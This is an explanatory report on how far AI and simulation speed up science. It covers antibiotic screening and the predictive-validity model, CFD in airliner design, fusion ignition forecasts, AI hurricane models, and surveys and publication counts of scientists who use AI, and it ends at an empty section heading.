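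The 70 campaigns, which ran from 1995 to 2001, produced five leads, a success rate of 7%. None became a broad-spectrum drug candidate worth testing in patients. Vallance, who ran GSK's drug research at the time, wrote in *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development* (2014) that Pfizer got four leads from 62 screens. He put the industry's average success rate across all diseases at 80%. *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance* reports similar trouble in the 65 campaigns AstraZeneca ran between 2001 and 2010. *Are the physicochemical properties of antibacterial compounds really different from other drugs?* reports that both GSK and AstraZeneca found few hits, and that many attempts to improve them failed.

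Gupta and colleagues (2011), in *Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics*, estimated that at these rates it would take 2,066 screens to get one antibiotic that works in a new way, compared with 24 screens per drug in other areas. Part of this 86-fold difference arises because antibiotic screens were about 11 times less likely to find a lead (7% against 80%). The rest implies that an antibiotic lead was also about eight times less likely than other leads to become a drug.

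One GSK programme shows how long the later work can take. It began in 1998, and Vallance's slides show four successive compounds as chemists tried to remove risks to the heart, DNA, liver, testes and eyes. In late 2025, 27 years after the programme began, US regulators approved the last of the four, gepotidacin, for gonorrhoea, according to Dataconomy.

### Why bacteria were harder

Robotic screening had more success against other diseases. It produced drugs that regulate various processes in human cells, according to *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery*, and antivirals, according to *Antibacterial Discovery*.

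An antibiotic usually has to get into a bacterium and stay there. Bacteria have barriers that keep foreign molecules out and pumps that expel them, and Gram-negative species such as *E. coli* have an extra outer membrane. An isolated enzyme in a well has none of these defences, so a compound could perform very well in the screen and have no effect on a living bacterium. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, gives this as a main reason for the failures.

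The compounds were also badly suited to finding antibiotics. Companies had built their collections with human targets in mind, but many antibiotics are larger and more complex than typical drugs. Patients need very high concentrations of an antibiotic in the body, so even mild toxicity can rule one out. And a bacterium may be able to survive inside a patient without a gene that it needs in a dish.

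Screens on living bacteria have also done poorly, which suggests that getting compounds into the cell is not the whole problem. Pfizer used a mixture of enzyme and whole-bacteria screens and did no better than GSK. More recently, GARDP, a non-profit partnership that develops antibiotics, tested 48,015 compounds on living samples of two highly resistant Gram-negative species. It had chosen most of the compounds for properties that help molecules enter such bacteria. The screen gave two confirmed hits and no leads, as Rex and Bradford report in *48,015 → 0*. This was a severe test, because these species are among the hardest to kill. Still, the result suggests that the collections held very few good compounds, a problem that better tests cannot fix.

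Hepatitis C shows what a better test can do when good compounds are available. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells, and tests on its isolated proteins predicted little about patients. A decade later researchers made replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves inside cultured cells. Robots could then screen for compounds that stopped the copying. Scannell and colleagues say that replicons were critical to discovering most of the first drugs that act directly on the virus. Those drugs made it possible to cure hepatitis C quickly.

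### A better test or a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley built a model to compare the value of better tests with that of larger searches. A simple version gives every candidate two numbers, its score on a laboratory test (S) and its true quality in patients (Q), both measured in standard deviations from the average. Predictive validity, ρ, is the correlation between them, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If both numbers follow a bell curve, then

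Q = ρ × S + an error unrelated to S

The error averages zero, so a company that tests N candidates and picks the top scorer can expect

true quality = ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | True quality if ρ = 0.5 | True quality if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

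With a validity of 0.5, testing 100,000 compounds instead of 10,000 raises the expected quality of the top-scoring compound from 1.93 to 2.19. Raising the validity to 0.6 and testing only 10,000 gives 2.31. The company would have to screen about 300,000 compounds, 30 times as many, to match that with the old test. A larger search helps little because the highest scores rise slowly as N grows, and much of a very high score on a weak test is luck.

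The full model calculates the chance that a chosen candidate is good enough to work in patients. Scannell and colleagues find that if one in 1,000 candidates is good enough and the company takes the top one in 10,000, raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the chance of success from 5% to 10%. Getting the same improvement from a larger search would take about 40 times as many candidates.

Screening more candidates helps more when the test is good. In the simple version, screening ten times as many adds about 0.5 to the winner's quality at a validity of 0.9, but only 0.1 at 0.2. Running several poor tests in a row doesn't fully make up for the lack of a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one true success for every 14 candidates screened. With three successive tests at a validity of 0.6, finding one takes 70 candidates, and a smaller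 share of those selected are good. A second test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts little about how a drug will work in patients.

Scannell and colleagues use the model to explain a puzzle that Lewis raised. In the early 1930s the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and discovered Prontosil, the first useful antibiotic. Seven decades later, companies screened about 10 million compounds and found nothing. If Domagk's mice had a validity of 0.8, the best of 200 dyes would have an expected quality of 2.2, compared with only 1.1 for the best of 10 million compounds screened with a validity of 0.2. A modern enzyme screen would probably have missed one of Domagk's dyes, which protected mice but had no effect on bacteria in a dish because the body had to convert it into its active form.

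The values 0.8 and 0.2 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Domagk also had an easier task, because he was looking for a drug against streptococci, which lack the outer membrane of Gram-negative bacteria, while the later screens were for drugs that work on many species. He may also have been lucky in the dyes he tested. The model assumes that both searches draw on equally good collections of compounds, which GARDP's result gives reason to doubt for antibiotics.

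The comparison also leaves out cost and time. A 0.1 gain in validity may be worth as much as a 30-fold larger search, but it could cost more and take longer to achieve. Hepatitis C researchers waited ten years for replicons, whereas a company can often buy more robots within months. The model is still a strong argument against paying for faster screening when the test is poor.

### Antibiotics found with AI

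AI has made the searches much larger. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used machine learning to search more than 100 million molecules, according to Schleunes's *Artificial Intelligence Discovers Potent Antibiotic*. The team found halicin, a former candidate diabetes drug that kills several drug-resistant bacteria. MIT's Antibiotics-AI Project reports in *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* that it has discovered or designed nine antibiotics. It has searched more than 70 billion molecules by computer and tested about 38,000 on bacteria.

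Newer systems also design molecules. Genetic Literacy Project's *When superbugs threaten vulnerable children* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which some of the same MIT researchers used generative AI to create compounds that work against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. AI can also find new ways to attack bacteria. One compound, A1, blocks an enzyme that no small-molecule antibiotic had targeted in the gonorrhoea bacterium, according to Drug Discovery News' *AI helps uncover new antibiotic candidates against drug resistant gonorrhea*.

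AI has also begun to help after the search. MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* describes how researchers narrowed the results of another search to a single molecule, enterololin, and then used AI to work out how it acts, which normally takes extensive laboratory work.

In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient had received phages (viruses that infect bacteria) designed by its AI model. The patient's *E. coli* infection had resisted both antibiotics and existing phages (Bender, *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*, 2026). The new phages eliminated the bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not disclosed whether the patient got better (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*, 2026).

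These searches have done better than the enzyme screens at finding compounds that kill living bacteria, but that is the easier part of developing an antibiotic. Rex and Bradford point out that halicin lacked other properties that a drug needs, and AI has yet to produce an approved antibiotic. Halicin is only six years old, so the lack of approvals is still weak evidence about whether AI picks better candidates.

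### What AI improves

One researcher told Scientific American that AI can find hundreds of thousands of preclinical candidates in hours, where older methods took three to six years to find any. This increases throughput, but whether more of those candidates will work in patients depends on how well laboratory tests predict a drug's effects in patients, because a model trained on laboratory results learns to predict those results.

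Suppose a physical test has a validity of 0.5, and an AI model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the test. If the scores carry no other information about patients, the model's validity is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The top-scoring molecule out of 100 million screened with the model would have an expected quality of about 2.3, compared with 1.93 for the best of 10,000 screened with the physical test. The AI search is better, but screening 10,000 times as many molecules brings only about the same benefit as raising the physical test's validity from 0.5 to 0.6.

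AI can raise validity if it combines different kinds of evidence. MIT's project has also tested more than 100,000 molecules on human cells, which helps exclude compounds that are toxic to people as well as bacteria. Scannell and Bosley's model supports this approach because it shows that tests add most when each measures something different that matters to patients. Generative design might also help by supplying better candidates than the old collections held.

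Scannell expected AI to have a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity, because AI had made the most progress in chemistry while the industry mainly lacked good disease models. He also argued that poor disease models cannot produce the data needed to train a good AI. Today's AI systems are much stronger than those he was judging, but they still have few successful treatments to learn from for a disease like Alzheimer's. His argument is weaker where researchers can collect good data cheaply, for example by testing compounds on living bacteria.

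The most direct way to measure an AI model's validity is to have it score drugs whose results in patients are already known. Those results must not be in its training data, or the model may reproduce them instead of predicting them. Scannell and colleagues warn that reliably telling a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes hundreds of drugs. Past trials are also a biased sample because they include only drugs that looked good in earlier tests, so they cannot show which good drugs those tests rejected.

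A fairer comparison would give the AI model and the existing method the same list of candidates. Researchers would then put each method's top choices, and some candidates that both rejected, through the same later test, without telling the testers which were which. If more of the AI's choices pass, the AI has better validity for that test. If the AI's advantage appears only when it can search a longer list, the gain comes from throughput or from better candidates on that list. The later test should be as close to patients as possible, because agreement between two laboratory tests may only mean that they share faults.

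AI might improve validity most by helping scientists invent better tests, such as the replicons used to screen hepatitis C drugs. Companies can patent a new molecule, but they have weak incentives to pay for a new test, because once a trial shows that the test pointed to the right target, competitors can pursue that target without having paid for the test. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

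## Engineering records of simulation replacing physical tests

Engineers can often compare a simulation with the finished machine, whereas drug companies rarely find out how well their laboratory tests predict results in patients. Aircraft makers, fusion physicists and weather forecasters have made such comparisons for decades, so their records show which physical tests simulation replaced and whether the whole project finished sooner.

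### Wind tunnels and wings

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates how air flows around a shape. A program divides the space around a wing into millions of small cells and uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate the speed and pressure of the air in each one. Scientists have known these equations since the 19th century, but no computer can calculate the smallest eddies in the turbulent air around a whole aircraft. Engineers therefore use approximate formulas for turbulence, which cause many of the errors in the results.

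The alternative to computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is to measure the forces on a scale model in a wind tunnel. In a 2003 press release, Boeing said that a model takes nearly four months to build, and that craftsmen make much of it by hand, often to within 0.15 millimetres. Even a slight change in the twist of a wing requires a new one, as Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) point out in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, whereas an engineer using CFD only has to edit a file.

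Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, developed around 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, according to a chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* by Ball (2008), one of its chief engineers. The 2003 press release gave the number for the 767 as "more than 50" and a forecast of at most a dozen for the new aircraft. The count of 77 is consistent with "more than 50", but Boeing may have included small modifications in one figure and not the other. Either way, the number fell by a factor of at least four.

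Total testing fell less. Tinoco (2009), also of Boeing, shows the same chart in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* but reports a 50% reduction in tunnel testing for the aircraft's outer shape. If both figures cover the same period, engineers must have tested each remaining wing more thoroughly or used the tunnel more for other parts.

CFD is best for comparing many shapes in a few conditions, especially near cruising speed, where the air flows smoothly over most of the wing. Once a wind-tunnel model exists, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan note, the tunnel is cheaper for testing that one shape at hundreds of combinations of speed, angle and control settings. The tunnel was also more reliable for take-off and landing, when the flaps are out and the air can break away from the wing. CFD programs tended to overestimate the maximum lift in those conditions.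 Spalart and Venkatakrishnan did not expect unlimited computing power to solve these problems, because the approximations for turbulence would remain.

Even with good programs, people need to know which results to distrust. Tinoco describes a 2006 workshop at which several teams predicted how a small fairing would change the drag on a model aircraft. Their results varied widely, although all the programs were considered validated. The organisers then discarded predictions that showed an implausibly large region of separated flow or odd pressures on the wing. The rest agreed with each other, and a NASA wind-tunnel test confirmed them in October 2007. The experts could do this only because they had seen many earlier comparisons between CFD and experiments.

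### Whether airliners arrived sooner

Airliners have taken longer to develop since Boeing began testing fewer wings. The table shows the time from each programme's launch to its first delivery to an airline.

| Aircraft | Launch | First delivery | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | July 1978 | August 1982 | 4.1 years |
| 777 | October 1990 | May 1995 | 4.6 years |
| 787 | April 2004 | September 2011 | 7.4 years |
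| 777X | November 2013 | None by November 2026 | 13 years so far |

Most of the delays had little to do with the shape of the wing. For the 787, Boeing had outside suppliers build large sections of the aircraft, and some sections arrived unfinished. In 2009 a ground test showed that the joint between the wing and the body needed strengthening, and in 2010 an electrical fire broke out on a test flight. The fuselage of a 777X tore open in a strength test in 2019, and regulators became stricter after two crashes of another Boeing model, the 737 MAX. In September 2026 Boeing announced a further delay because the 777X's engines still lacked certification, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. By November certification was heading for yet another delay, according to Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*

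We cannot tell from these dates how long the same aircraft would have taken without CFD. The 787 was also a more ambitious design, and composites made up half its structure. But Boeing originally planned to deliver the first 787 in 2008, about four years after launch, as long as the 767 took. So Boeing did not expect fewer wing tests to shorten the programme. It could build several wind-tunnel models at once, so testing 66 fewer wings saved much less than 66 times four months. Tunnel tests for noise, icing and other problems were still due to run until early 2006.

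Much of the benefit to Boeing was better wings. Tinoco says that the company turned to CFD out of "desperation" because it could not meet its drag targets in the 1980s by trial and error. A 1% difference in lift-to-drag ratio matters a great deal to an airline's fuel bill, so a better wing was worth having even if it was not ready any sooner.

Regulators also still wanted flight tests. Ball called this "certification by demonstration" in 2008 and asked when certification by simulation would come. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan report that by 2016 engineers were working on using CFD to certify small changes to existing designs. They attribute the caution to the risk that a flaw discovered in flight tests could force a company to redesign the whole wing.

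### Fusion forecasts that failed

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California had to rely on simulation much more heavily, because it can run only about ten full-scale fusion experiments a year. It fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. The goal was ignition, which the facility defines as fusion releasing more energy than the laser delivers.

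Simulations had predicted that the designs tested up to 2012 would ignite, or at least come close enough for the fusion to heat its own fuel substantially, but they did neither. Crandall's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (July 2012), a US Energy Department review, reported that the experiments had reached 0.1 on a scale where 1.0 corresponds to an output of one megajoule. The laser and measuring instruments had worked very well, so the review attributed the failure to the simulations.

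The simulations overestimated how much of the laser's energy reached the capsule, and physicists had to apply a correction of up to 60% to match what they saw. The fuel was also less evenly compressed than the simulations predicted. The most damaging error concerned the implosion speed. The design called for 370 kilometres per second, but above about 300 too much of the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and the output fell.

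That last error shows why a simulation can mislead even a team that only wants to rank its options. If every prediction had been ten times too high, the best design would still have ranked first. But the simulations predicted better results from faster implosions in the range the team was searching, where faster implosions did worse, so their predictive validity there was poor. The reviewers concluded that the simulations were of limited use for choosing the next experiments.

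Later experiments revealed more of the causes. In *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, Osolin (2015) reports that even detailed simulations run after the shots had overestimated the output by a factor of three to ten. They had left out some effects and underestimated others, including uneven X-rays and the disturbance from a thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place. For one shot from March 2012, the best earlier two-dimensional simulation had overestimated the output by a factor of 15. A three-dimensional simulation that included the new effects overestimated it by a factor of only 1.5. The new simulation explained a known result, which is easier than forecasting one, but the physicists learned from it what to fix.

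### Fusion forecasts that worked

In August 2021 a shot produced 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser's energy. Attempts to repeat it gave very different results, because tiny defects in the capsules and small variations in the laser had large effects. These disappointing repeats turned out to be valuable, since they showed how much the output of a single design could vary. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* how the team used them:

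1. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different combinations of flaws and trained a neural network to imitate the results.
2. For each real shot, they searched for the flaws that best explained the measurements. This took about a million trial calculations, which only the fast neural network made practical.
3. They combined the flaws from all the shots to estimate how likely each kind was.
4. They applied those likely flaws to a new design, using a few dozen fresh simulations to adapt the network.

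The new design had a thicker capsule and used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy instead of 1.9. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that, days before the shot, the team told the laboratory's leaders that the chance of ignition was just over 50%. On 5 December 2022 the shot produced 3.15 megajoules, the first ignition in a laboratory.

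Accounts differ on the forecast probability of success. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%, compared with 7% for the 2021 design. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, published in *Science* by Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025), gives more than 70%, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports the figure as 74%. One successful shot isn't enough to tell whether 48% or 74% was the better forecast. Stronger evidence comes from later shots with the same laser energy, which Kustowski and colleagues say matched their predictions.

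Physicists designed the successful experiment using conventional simulations and ten years of results, not machine learning. Better capsules and a more powerful laser also helped. The forecast raised their confidence but did not replace the experiment. Such forecasts could save time by helping physicists choose which designs to test. For example, the team gave one untested design an 83% chance of ignition and a less variable one a 93% chance.

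Simulation greatly sped up the project, because without it the facility would have had to find a working design by trial and error, at ten full-scale shots a year. But ignition came ten years after the campaign that was meant to achieve it, because the physicists needed real shots to discover what their simulations lacked. Brian Spears, who leads the machine-learning work, told Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) that a model cannot include physics that nobody knows yet.

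### Hurricanes as free tests

Weather forecasters get far more chances to check their predictions. A conventional weather model resembles CFD on the scale of the planet. It starts from today's measurements and calculates how the air will move. Newer AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere usually leads to the next. They replace conventional simulations rather than physical tests, and forecasters still need satellites, balloons and aircraft to measure the starting conditions.

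AI weather models have existed in some form since about 2022 and matured in the 2025 hurricane season, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model that year. By the end of the season, the model was among the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms, a hurricane researcher told Meszaros (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). New models usually take years of refinement to perform that well.

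The model did even better in 2026. Up to 6 September, its forecasts of storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific beat the center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to the meteorologist Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. It had also beaten the official forecasts at most time ranges in 2025. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones, and the most accurate strength forecasts came from a method that blends several models and corrects their biases. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the improvement can give people an extra day of warning.

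Conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, Meszaros reports, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore in the western Panhandle in early October 2026. A single storm proves little, but DeepMind's model was also more accurate on average over the season.

Frequent checks also expose bad models quickly. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) notes that AI hurricane models vary widely in quality. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but underestimated storm strength so badly that simple historical averages were more accurate. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction, which cut the error to a third of its previous size when they applied it to the 2025 storms. They found and addressed the fault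 within about a year, whereas the fusion physicists needed several years to find theirs.

The difference comes largely from the number of comparisons. If forecasters run a model every six hours during a week-long storm, they get 28 forecasts and can check each one against the storm's actual position within days. Forecasts made six hours apart share many of the same errors, so these are not 28 independent tests. Still, forecasters get hundreds of results in a busy season without having to build or fire anything.

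Better forecasts have not removed the human steps that follow. Lowry describes how the DeepMind model's early predictions for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, jumped around even though its average error was the lowest. The National Hurricane Center deliberately changes its forecasts more gradually because officials have to decide whether to evacuate people and cannot reverse that decision every six hours.

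### What a simulation needs

In these cases, simulation worked best where scientists knew the governing laws, where the new problem resembled ones they had already tested, and where they could check predictions cheaply and often. The table shows whether each case, and a new drug, meets these conditions.

| | Airliner wing at cruise | Fusion capsule in 2012 | Hurricane track | New drug in patients |
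|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing laws | Known, with good approximations | Known in part, with important effects missing | Known, though AI learns from records instead | Mostly unknown for the body as a whole |
| Similar to earlier cases | Yes | No | Usually | Often not |
| Time to check a prediction | Months in a wind tunnel | Weeks between full-scale shots | Days | Years |

A field doesn't have to meet every condition equally well. The AI weather models work without solving the equations of the atmosphere because they have so many records to learn from. Those records still depend partly on the equations, because weather centres use conventional, equation-based models to fill the gaps between measurements. Fusion, by contrast, had a great deal of theory and few experiments, and its forecasts became reliable only after repeated shots of nearly the same design.

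Some problems in biology come close to meeting the conditions. Predicting the shape of a protein is one, because AlphaFold could learn from a large archive of solved structures and researchers could check its predictions against new ones. Simulating a living cell is much harder. The laws of chemistry apply to every molecule in it, but nobody has measured all the molecules or could calculate their behaviour for long enough. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that machine learning has extended some simulations of proteins and fats a million-fold, from nanoseconds to milliseconds. But those simulations cover only a few of a cell's parts, and a human cell takes about a day to divide, nearly 100 million times longer than a millisecond.

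Screening robots make cells cheap to test, so an AI model could be trained to predict the results, much as weather models came to predict storms. A laboratory could then skip many cell tests, but those tests would not become any better at predicting how patients respond.

Drug testing in patients meets none of the conditions well. Scientists lack laws that would let them calculate how a whole body responds to a drug, and many new drugs act on targets that no earlier medicine has affected. Checking a prediction can take years, and doctors can't give the same untreated patient two different drugs to see which works better. Fusion is a discouraging precedent, because its physics was much better understood than human biology and the simulations were still wrong by a factor of three to ten.

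A very capable AI might find patterns in medical data that people have missed, and so need fewer new measurements. Hospital records cover millions of patients, but they mostly describe existing treatments. Doctors choose those treatments partly according to how ill each patient is, which makes it hard to tell what a treatment caused. Weather agencies had spent decades measuring the whole atmosphere before anyone trained an AI on the results. Researchers could build a comparable record for new drugs only by giving them to people and waiting to observe the effects.

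## What scientists who use AI report and publish

Most scientists started using AI only in the past few years, so they don't have long records like those of aircraft makers and weather forecasters. Much of the evidence on how AI has changed scientists' work comes from surveys and counts of the papers they publish.

### A survey of 637 scientists

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how they use AI and what holds their research back. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

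Nearly a quarter of all respondents said that physical experiments or data collection now held them back, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. These figures come from *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study.

A growing backlog suggests that tests are scarcer than ideas, but it doesn't show whether discovery has sped up. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a year and used to think of 12. With AI it thinks of 30, so its backlog grows by 20 a year instead of 2. It still runs only 10 tests, so it will discover more only if it picks better hypotheses from the longer list. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer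 projects in their own work. Safer projects may succeed more often, but each success may matter less.

The sample may not represent scientists in general. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the journalist Peter Hall points out that the team recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Other surveys show how much results can depend on who is asked and what they are asked. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied academics enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, and 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But in a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide, only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work, according to *Charting a Course for AI in Science* in Issues in Science and Technology.

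### Why the hours may mislead

For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours means doing the same work in 38, a speedup of about 1.18. Even that modest gain may be too high, because nobody timed the respondents, who had to compare their week with an imaginary one without AI. They may also have counted hours for work they would never have done by hand. For example, a scientist who would have drawn only one version of a chart may ask AI for ten and feel that it saved a whole day.

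Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% told Codreanu's team that they spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking gains just over five. The share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean running an experiment. AI also creates work for some other people. If it saves an author two hours on a draft but three reviewers each need an extra hour to find its mistakes, the net result is a loss of one hour.

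The estimate could also be too low, because it may leave out work that scientists could not have done without AI, such as writing code in an unfamiliar language.

Companies' usage records don't rely on people's memory, but their results vary by product. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a finding by Codreanu's team that data analysis and modelling made up 42% of interactions with Google's Gemini. Among the academics Liao and colleagues studied, reading and writing made up more than half of scientific messages to ChatGPT. Those academics asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, so they were still closely involved in the work.

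### Language models and the number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure scientists' output directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*. They examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They asked a language model to rewrite older abstracts, compared the originals with the rewrites, and used the differences in wording to detect AI's help in newer abstracts. They counted each author as adopting AI from the date of their first flagged paper, then compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged papers.

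After scientists adopted AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and by 60% on the social science archive SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv. This makes sense if AI mainly saves time on writing in English.

The way the team dated adoption inflates these figures. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show why. Suppose an author posts two papers a month on average, and a meaningless detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, and months with few papers are more likely to have none. With typical random variation, the author's average for that month is only 1.6 papers. Later months return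 to 2, so output seems to rise by 25% even though nothing has changed. In general, if the detector flags a share p of papers,

apparent rise = 1 / (1 − p) − 1

Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on arXiv papers, but flagged any abstract that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find". Output still seemed to rise by about 45%, compared with 43% when they used an AI detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the rise. Their new methods avoid the problem or adjust for it. One identifies adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compares authors' output in early 2022 and early 2024. The estimated increases are now smaller, at about 7% to 25%, and the team does not claim that AI caused them. Scientists with several projects ready to write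 up have more reason to use AI, so even these figures may overstate its effect.

The study's results on quality don't depend on the date of adoption. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished writing is therefore no longer a sign of careful research, though these results don't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

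### AI as a research method

Scientists can also use AI to do the research itself, for example by training a neural network to classify galaxies. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for this kind of use and found it in about 311,000, or 0.75%. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most predate today's language models.

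Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of this gap could exist even if AI had no effect, because the team classed scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If AI papers were scattered at random, an author of 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having at least one, and an author of three papers would have a 2% chance. The gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but some of those scientists would have become more prolific later even without AI.

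Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI received about twice as many citations a year as other papers and appeared more often in leading journals. But citations measure attention, which may not reflect quality, and AI has been a fashionable subject.

The team also used a language model to place papers on a map, with similar papers close together. A batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than the same number of other papers. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which resembles the streetlight effect found in genetics. The figure does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%, because AI papers are still a small share of the total. AI papers also share a vocabulary, which may put them closer together on the map whatever their subject.

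### Which fields publish more

More capable AI systems, which can work through a research task for hours, arrived in late 2025. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for their effect by counting arXiv papers, without trying to detect AI use in them. The table shows how much the number of papers grew in the first nine months of each year compared with the same months of the year before, excluding papers also listed under computer science.

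| Field | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

Growth in output sped up most in fields where people can do all their work at a desk. In particle physics, theorists' output accelerated and experimenters' did not, even though the two groups share conferences and funders. We would expect this difference if physical work were the bottleneck in experimental fields. But when Contaldi measured each group against its earlier trend, the two rose by similar amounts, and the experimenters' trend was too noisy to settle the question.

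An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of Contaldi's paper in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

Delay could produce the same pattern, because a theorist can start and finish a paper in months, while an experiment that AI helped plan in early 2026 may not lead to a paper until 2028. If experimental fields still show no acceleration by then, the evidence for a physical bottleneck will be much stronger.

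### Peer review as a queue

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap, but the limit had no visible effect in its first three weeks. Contaldi had expected little effect because about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics submissions came from more authors rather than from a few people posting many papers.

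ArXiv only screens papers, while journals also have to find experts to review them. Those experts are mostly unpaid, and many are now writing more papers themselves. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, papers arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. If capacity and submissions are both in papers per month, the average number of months from submission to decision is

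1 / (capacity − submissions)

A journal that can handle 110 papers a month and receives 100 will take a tenth of a month, on average, to process each one. If submissions rise 9% to 109, the average becomes a whole month, ten times as long. If they double to 200, the backlog grows by 90 papers a month and reaches nearly ten months of work after a year. Real reviews take much longer than a tenth of a month, but they also slow down sharply as reviewers run out of spare time.

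AI can add capacity for peer review. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote, without human help, 21% of the reviews at a large machine-learning conference in late 2025. An AI reviewer can look for errors in statistics or code, but it cannot repeat a mouse experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

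Other scientists can read a preprint at once, so a slow journal does not necessarily slow discovery. The time they spend deciding what to trust may slow it more. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer use good writing to judge a paper may rely on the author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt the outsiders AI has helped most.

### The disowned materials study

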